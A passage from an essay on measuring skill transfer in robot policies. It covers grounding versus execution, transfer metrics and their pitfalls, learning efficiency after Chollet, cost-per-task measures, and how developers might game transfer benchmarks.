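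### Equal grounding, unequal success

Two agents can understand an instruction equally well and still differ in how often they carry it out. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From Intention to Execution*, ran several robot policies on 50 simulated tabletop tasks. They recorded whether the gripper came close to the right object, whether it grasped the object, and whether the robot finished the task:

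| Policy | Approached the right object | Grasped it | Finished the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, trained on one robot dataset | 89.5% | 66.7% | 48.9% |
| Magma | 85.4% | 46.5% | 21.6% |
| π0, pretrained on more robot data, then fine-tuned | 84.5% | 54.4% | 30.4% |

Magma and the fine-tuned π0 approached the right object about equally often, but π0 finished 1.4 times as many tasks. Approaching an object is an easy test of grounding, since the gripper only has to pass near it and some scenes contained just two objects. With distractors and an indirect description, the rate of approaching the right object fell to 55.6% for Magma and 38.9% for the fine-tuned π0, so the two don't ground language equally well in all conditions. Even so, all three policies failed many tasks after approaching the right object.

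Researchers can fix this part of the proposal by scoring which object the agent chooses, as in the two-mug test, or by measuring only whether navigation training improves manipulation at all.

A harder problem is that "grounding" may be several skills. *VLM4VLA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) turned nine vision-language models into robot policies, adding less than 1% new parameters and training them all in the same way. Models that were better at answering questions about images also did better on Calvin, a simulated manipulation benchmark, but question answering had no apparent correlation with performance on SimplerEnv or LIBERO. The smallest model, KosMos-2, came last on Calvin and first on SimplerEnv. The missing correlations are weak evidence for separate skills, because the nine SimplerEnv scores all lay between 45% and 60% and each was based on only 96 attempts. A real relationship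 could easily go undetected in so narrow a range.

The researchers also fine-tuned models on embodied skills, such as pointing at objects and answering questions about robot recordings, then trained them to control a robot. Training on one set of questions raised a model's score on similar questions by 60%, yet none of the fine-tuned models did better on Calvin than the originals. The researchers suspect that answering questions and controlling an arm require different visual features. Training a model's vision component on robot actions and then freezing it raised success on SimplerEnv from 27.6% to 45.7%, which supports this explanation.

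More encouragingly, *GroundingPI* (2026) reports that more pretraining on locating objects in images improved later learning of robot actions, and that the benefit depended on the mix of exercises. Dense grounding (locating many objects in an image) contributed most of the spatial ability, and reading text in images seemed to strengthen it. So tasks do share skills, but the useful one here may be locating things precisely rather than answering questions about them.

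### Results that mislead

Transfer can fail because an agent can't apply a skill it has learned. A policy that outputs six joint angles can't control an arm with seven joints, even if it has learned the task well. The model in *VLMs are Native Action Models* (2026) outputs gripper positions and orientations instead. After training on a six-jointed arm, it averaged 62.2% success on a seven-jointed one, compared with 63.9% on the original. This was transfer between robots rather than task families, but it suggests that evaluators could address the problem by giving the source and target tasks a common interface and checking that a script with perfect information can do the target task through it.

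Transfer can also seem to succeed when the agent learned the target skill elsewhere. Invented names guard against this, so they can show that one robot task taught the agent something it used in another. *How Do VLAs Effectively Inherit from VLMs?* (2025) instead tests whether web knowledge reaches a robot's actions. It uses emojis, which are common on the web but almost absent from robot recordings, so a policy that succeeds at a manipulation task with emojis must combine motor skills from robot data with knowledge from the web.

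A robot that fetches the red mug is equally useful to its owner wherever it learned "red". But if we ignore where the ability came from, a transfer score measures what the robot can do, and an ordinary manipulation test would measure that just as well.

### Better agents can show less transfer

Suppose researchers run the same experiment on an older and a newer agent, and measure success at manipulation each time. The figures are invented:

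| | Older agent | Newer agent |
|---|---|---|
| Before any training in the experiment | 10% | 80% |
| After navigation training | 40% | 84% |
| After manipulation training instead | 70% | 90% |
| **Gain from navigation training** | 30 points | 4 points |
| **Transfer ratio** | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| **Share of the remaining gap closed** | 0.33 | 0.20 |

The newer agent has the higher success rate in every condition but shows less transfer by all three measures, because it could already do most of the task.

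The last row uses the Perfection Gap Factor, which Sachdeva, Uppal and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Transfer in Vision-Language Models*, proposed to make gains comparable between easy and hard tasks:

$$\text{share of gap closed} = \frac{S - U}{C - U}$$

As in the transfer ratio, *S* is the target score after source training and *U* is the score without it. *C* is the highest possible score, usually 100%. The formula adjusts for the smaller room for improvement at high scores, but the result excludes any benefit from what the agent knew before the experiment. When *U* is close to *C*, small changes in score also produce large changes in the result. If *C* is 99%, a drop from 98% to 97% counts as −1, while a drop from 50% to 49% counts as only −0.02.

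Researchers could instead report the score after navigation training, which rises from 40% to 84% in the invented example. That score keeps rising as agents improve, but it includes what they already knew about manipulation. The gain from navigation training excludes that knowledge but shrinks as agents improve. It is therefore best to report both, and to replace target tasks once agents can do them without help.

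Real robots show a similar pattern. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Legacy Data Start to Help?*, gave a humanoid new cameras and grippers, then tested whether demonstrations from the old hardware still helped. The task was the same on both, so this is transfer between versions of a robot. Each success rate comes from 60 trials:

| Task and data from the new hardware | New data only | Old data added | Gain | Share of gap closed |
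|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert flower, early data | 10.0% | 10.0% | 0 points | 0% |
| Insert flower, better data | 23.3% | 86.7% | 63.4 points | 83% |
| Insert pen, early data | 56.7% | 65.0% | 8.3 points | 19% |
| Insert pen, better data | 71.7% | 98.3% | 26.6 points | 94% |
| Insert pen, most data | 85.0% | 93.3% | 8.3 points | 55% |

They conclude that old data is useless until the robot has some competence at the task, then helps a lot, then helps less as success approaches 100%. The gains shrink near 100% partly because a policy at 85% can't improve by more than 15 points. It is less certain that the robot needs some competence before old data helps. The early datasets differed from the better ones in quality as well as in the success rates they produced. The early pen data produced a success rate of 56.7%, so by their conclusion old data should have helped a lot, but it didn't. Poor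 demonstrations could explain both small gains.

If some useful transfer appears only after a certain amount of practice on the target task, zero-shot tests will miss it. For example, an agent might learn something from navigation that helps it grasp objects only after it has practised grasping for an hour. Researchers could look for this by testing at several points during practice.

### Which tasks, and in which direction?

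Two studies of the same method could reach opposite conclusions about transfer if they train on different numbers of tasks. *Sharing Corrections across Tasks* (2026) describes networks that adjust the actions of an existing robot policy. After training on two tasks, three versions succeeded at them 87% to 94% of the time, up from 18%. On 18 other tasks, the original policy succeeded about 23% of the time, but the adjusted versions succeeded 1%, 5% and 20% of the time. Training on 16 and then 112 tasks reduced this harm and turned more failed attempts into successes in all three versions.

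Transfer also depends on the target task. *Continual World* (2021) trained agents on one simulated manipulation task and then a second, for every pair in a set of ten. Most of the transfer was positive, but some tasks interfered with each other. Average transfer varied three times as much with the choice of second task as with the choice of first, so a benchmark designer could raise or lower the overall score considerably by choosing different second tasks.

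Transfer between two tasks can also help in one direction and harm in the other. The most thorough evidence comes from language models. In *A helps B while B hurts A*, Siboni and Rostami (2026) created eight types of exercise from the same neuroscience papers and fine-tuned models on different mixtures of 6,000 examples. In one model, replacing an average exercise type with definitions raised accuracy by 5.3 percentage points on questions that combine several facts. Adding those questions to a mixture lowered accuracy on definitions by 1.9 points. The effect clearly differed between the two directions in 14 of the 28 pairs of exercise types, and in three pairs it was clearly positive in one direction and clearly negative in the other.

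*To Share or Not to Share?* (2020) derives a similar asymmetry mathematically for robots. In the simplified systems it analyzes, it is easier to guarantee that experience from a more aggressive robot will help a less aggressive one than the reverse.

Siboni and Rostami's results raise a further doubt about transfer as a measure of progress. The pattern of which exercises helped which others was much the same in models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. They conclude that transfer is a property of the data, and if so, a transfer score might depend more on the chosen tasks than on the agent. However, their figures compare each exercise with the average one, so they would not show whether transfer increased overall in larger models. Sachdeva and colleagues fine-tuned models on one visual task, tested them on others, and found that the average positive transfer was greater in larger models. Both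 findings could be true if the data determines which tasks help and the model affects how much, though neither study tested robots.

The best response to these objections is to publish the full source-by-target matrix, with the pairs fixed before the experiment. Li and colleagues fixed their pairs in advance when they tested related and mismatched material with GPT-6 Astra. They made the mismatched pairs by reshuffling the same sources, so neither condition had better material overall. Fixing the pairs in advance prevents researchers from picking ones that suit their conclusion, but it doesn't guarantee a sensible choice, as the poor "related" source for swap T showed.

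### Skill and the ability to acquire it

A broader argument about intelligence supports the premise that progress consists of gains in shared skills. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet argues that a high score at a known task is poor evidence of general ability, because developers can achieve it by adding built-in knowledge or training data. For example, a program could master any video game by storing enough situations and copying the action from the most similar one, but it would learn nothing useful for other tasks. Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, taking into account its built-in knowledge, its experience and how different the new tasks are.

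This supports testing transfer but also shows two limits of zero-shot tests. An agent that fails at first and succeeds 90% of the time after five minutes of practice is learning efficiently, yet its zero-shot score is zero. Chollet also wants tasks to be new to both the developers and the system. A published test of transfer from navigation to manipulation doesn't meet that condition, because developers can prepare for it.

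*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the latest version of Chollet's benchmark, measures efficiency by counting the actions a system needs to solve an unfamiliar environment and comparing the count with people's. Success rates alone can hide large differences in efficiency. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that systems with similar accuracy on earlier versions of the benchmark differed in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand. A robotics version could count the attempts or demonstrations needed to reach, say, 80% success on a new household task.

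Some criticisms of Chollet's work would also apply to such a test. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) objects that his definition assumes a constant rate of learning. Suppose one robot reaches 60% after ten demonstrations and 70% after a hundred, while another reaches 30% and then 95%. Which robot learns more efficiently depends on how many demonstrations are available, so researchers should publish the whole learning curve. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that Chollet's benchmarks may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle. A fixed set of robot tasks would have the same problem, which varied new tasks would reduce but not eliminate.

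Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, agree that speed of learning is the right measure but reject both human ability as the standard and generality as the goal. They argue that, with limited resources, a system that concentrates on one task will usually beat one that covers many, because tasks can compete for capacity. Their slogan is that the AI that folds proteins shouldn't be the one that folds laundry. On this view, the right measure is how quickly developers can produce a system that folds laundry well, whether or not it can find its way around a building.

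### The case for measuring useful work

Chollet accepts that task performance is the right measure when the task itself is the goal. Someone who needs a robot to load dishwashers cares about how many it loads, how often it needs help, and what this costs. They can reasonably ignore whether its skill came from navigation, video games or practice on a million dishwashers.

*Habilis-β* (2026) measures the first two directly, as tasks completed per hour and average time between human interventions during continuous work. A robot that completes 30 tasks in an hour and needs help twice averages 30 minutes between interventions. A success rate would not show its speed or its need for supervision. *Models Matter* (2026) estimates that a robot arm for tasks involving close physical contact would cost about $60,000 and, working 24 hours a day, would do about 75% as much as a person does in an eight-hour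 shift. It would be only a quarter as fast as the person but could still be worth buying.

*Physical AI* (2026) recommends measuring the cost of each success, including failed attempts, human help and a share of the cost of training. This makes it possible to compare specialists with generalists. In an invented example, a specialist costs $5,000 to train for one job, 20 cents per attempt to run, and fails 5% of the time. A generalist needs no extra training, but costs 50 cents per attempt and fails 15% of the time. A person finishes each failed task for $5:

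| Number of tasks | Specialist, cost per task | Generalist, cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $5.45 | $1.25 |
| 6,250 | $1.25 | $1.25 |
| 10,000 | $0.95 | $1.25 |

The specialist is cheaper for a frequent job, and the generalist is cheaper for an occasional one. Transfer matters to the buyer because it can lower the cost of training for each new job.

Comparisons between generalist and specialist policies don't show a clear winner. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) found that single-task experts were slightly better at their own tasks than policies trained on many, but improving one generalist took less computing power than training separate experts. *FIERCE* (2026), which turns generalists into specialists, notes that the generalist π0.7 reportedly matches specialised policies on selected tasks. *FIERCE* treats specialisation as a trade-off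 between performance and computation, and doesn't assume that a smaller, narrower policy is better.

The best specialist policy may also be one that began with general training. *Scalable and General Whole-Body Control for Cross-Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) trained one policy to control 12 humanoid robots. It earned about 85% of the reward that specialist policies earned on their own robots. After fine-tuning for each robot, it earned about 10% more than the specialists and learned faster than a policy starting from scratch. The transfer was between robot bodies, within one kind of task, but it weakens Goldfeder and colleagues' argument that developers should choose specialisation over generality, because general training may be the most efficient way to make a specialist.

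### Different measures for different purposes

A researcher, a buyer and a forecaster would each learn something different from the same measure:

| | Transfer score | Skill profile | Task success, speed and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Researcher** | whether learning one task helped with another | which skill is causing failures | whether an improvement matters in practice |
| **Buyer** | how well the robot might cope when its job changes | which jobs it is likely to fail at | whether it is worth the price |
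| **Forecaster** | whether progress will spread to tasks with little data | which weakness is holding back many tasks | how fast performance is improving at known tasks |

Measuring transfer is most useful to researchers, because they can control the training data and run comparison models. Buyers usually can't do either. Those whose needs change often would learn more from letting a robot practise one of their own tasks for a day than from its transfer ratio on someone else's benchmark.

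Forecasting is harder, because rising success at table clearing doesn't show whether the same robot will soon be able to repair bicycles, a task few people have recorded for robots to learn from. If training on other tasks keeps reducing the number of demonstrations needed for a new one, there is some reason to expect rapid progress on bicycle repair too. A single transfer score is too crude for such forecasts. Separate curves for each task are more informative, especially if they show how much practice successive generations of agents need to reach the same standard. In *What Transfers in Navigation?* (2026), more shared data continued to improve outdoor navigation, driving and drone flight after routine indoor navigation had mostly stopped improving. Extrapolating from the indoor results alone would have underestimated the value of more data for drones.

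### If developers optimised for transfer

A popular transfer benchmark would give developers reason to use broader training data and action interfaces that work on several robots, and both changes would be good. But Chollet's warning about optimising for a single metric also applies to transfer.

The easiest shortcut is to train on tasks very similar to those in the test. *HITCH* (2026) describes a vision-language model that controls a humanoid. After training on a set of basic tasks, with none from the SIMPLE or HumanoidArena benchmarks, the model succeeded 51.1% of the time on SIMPLE and 42.5% on HumanoidArena. Adding ten demonstrations of each SIMPLE task raised its SIMPLE score to 98.9% but lowered its HumanoidArena score to 28.8%. The model got better at carrying a box from a table to a shelf, which resembles the SIMPLE tasks, but worse at navigation and opening doors.

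The gain on SIMPLE is far too large to be chance, but the loss on HumanoidArena is less certain. The percentages are consistent with 80 episodes, which would put the drop just inside the margin of error, and when the model reasoned before acting, its score fell only from 41.3% to 38.8%. A developer who added near-copies of the SIMPLE tasks to the training data, instead of the tasks themselves, could probably get part of the SIMPLE gain and still call the result zero-shot.

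Developers could also raise a transfer ratio by undertraining the comparison model, so an independent evaluator should train that model, or at least set its training budget.

Developers might also avoid useful training to keep a task "unseen". In the HITCH experiment, a robot that had failed about half the time almost always succeeded after ten demonstrations per task. A developer seeking the best zero-shot score would leave out those demonstrations, even though a buyer who needed the tasks done would want them included. A benchmark could avoid rewarding this by scoring each agent before and after a small, fixed number of demonstrations.

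Keeping target tasks secret and changing them every round would make it harder to prepare near-copies of them. Evaluators could also check whether success on a target reflects a reusable skill. *PotARCin* (2026) does this for Chollet's original puzzles, on which leading models now score close to the maximum. It tests whether a model that has solved a puzzle can use the same rule in closely related ones. Similarly, evaluators could test a robot that has opened an unfamiliar door on a version with the handle on the other side, or on a door that slides.
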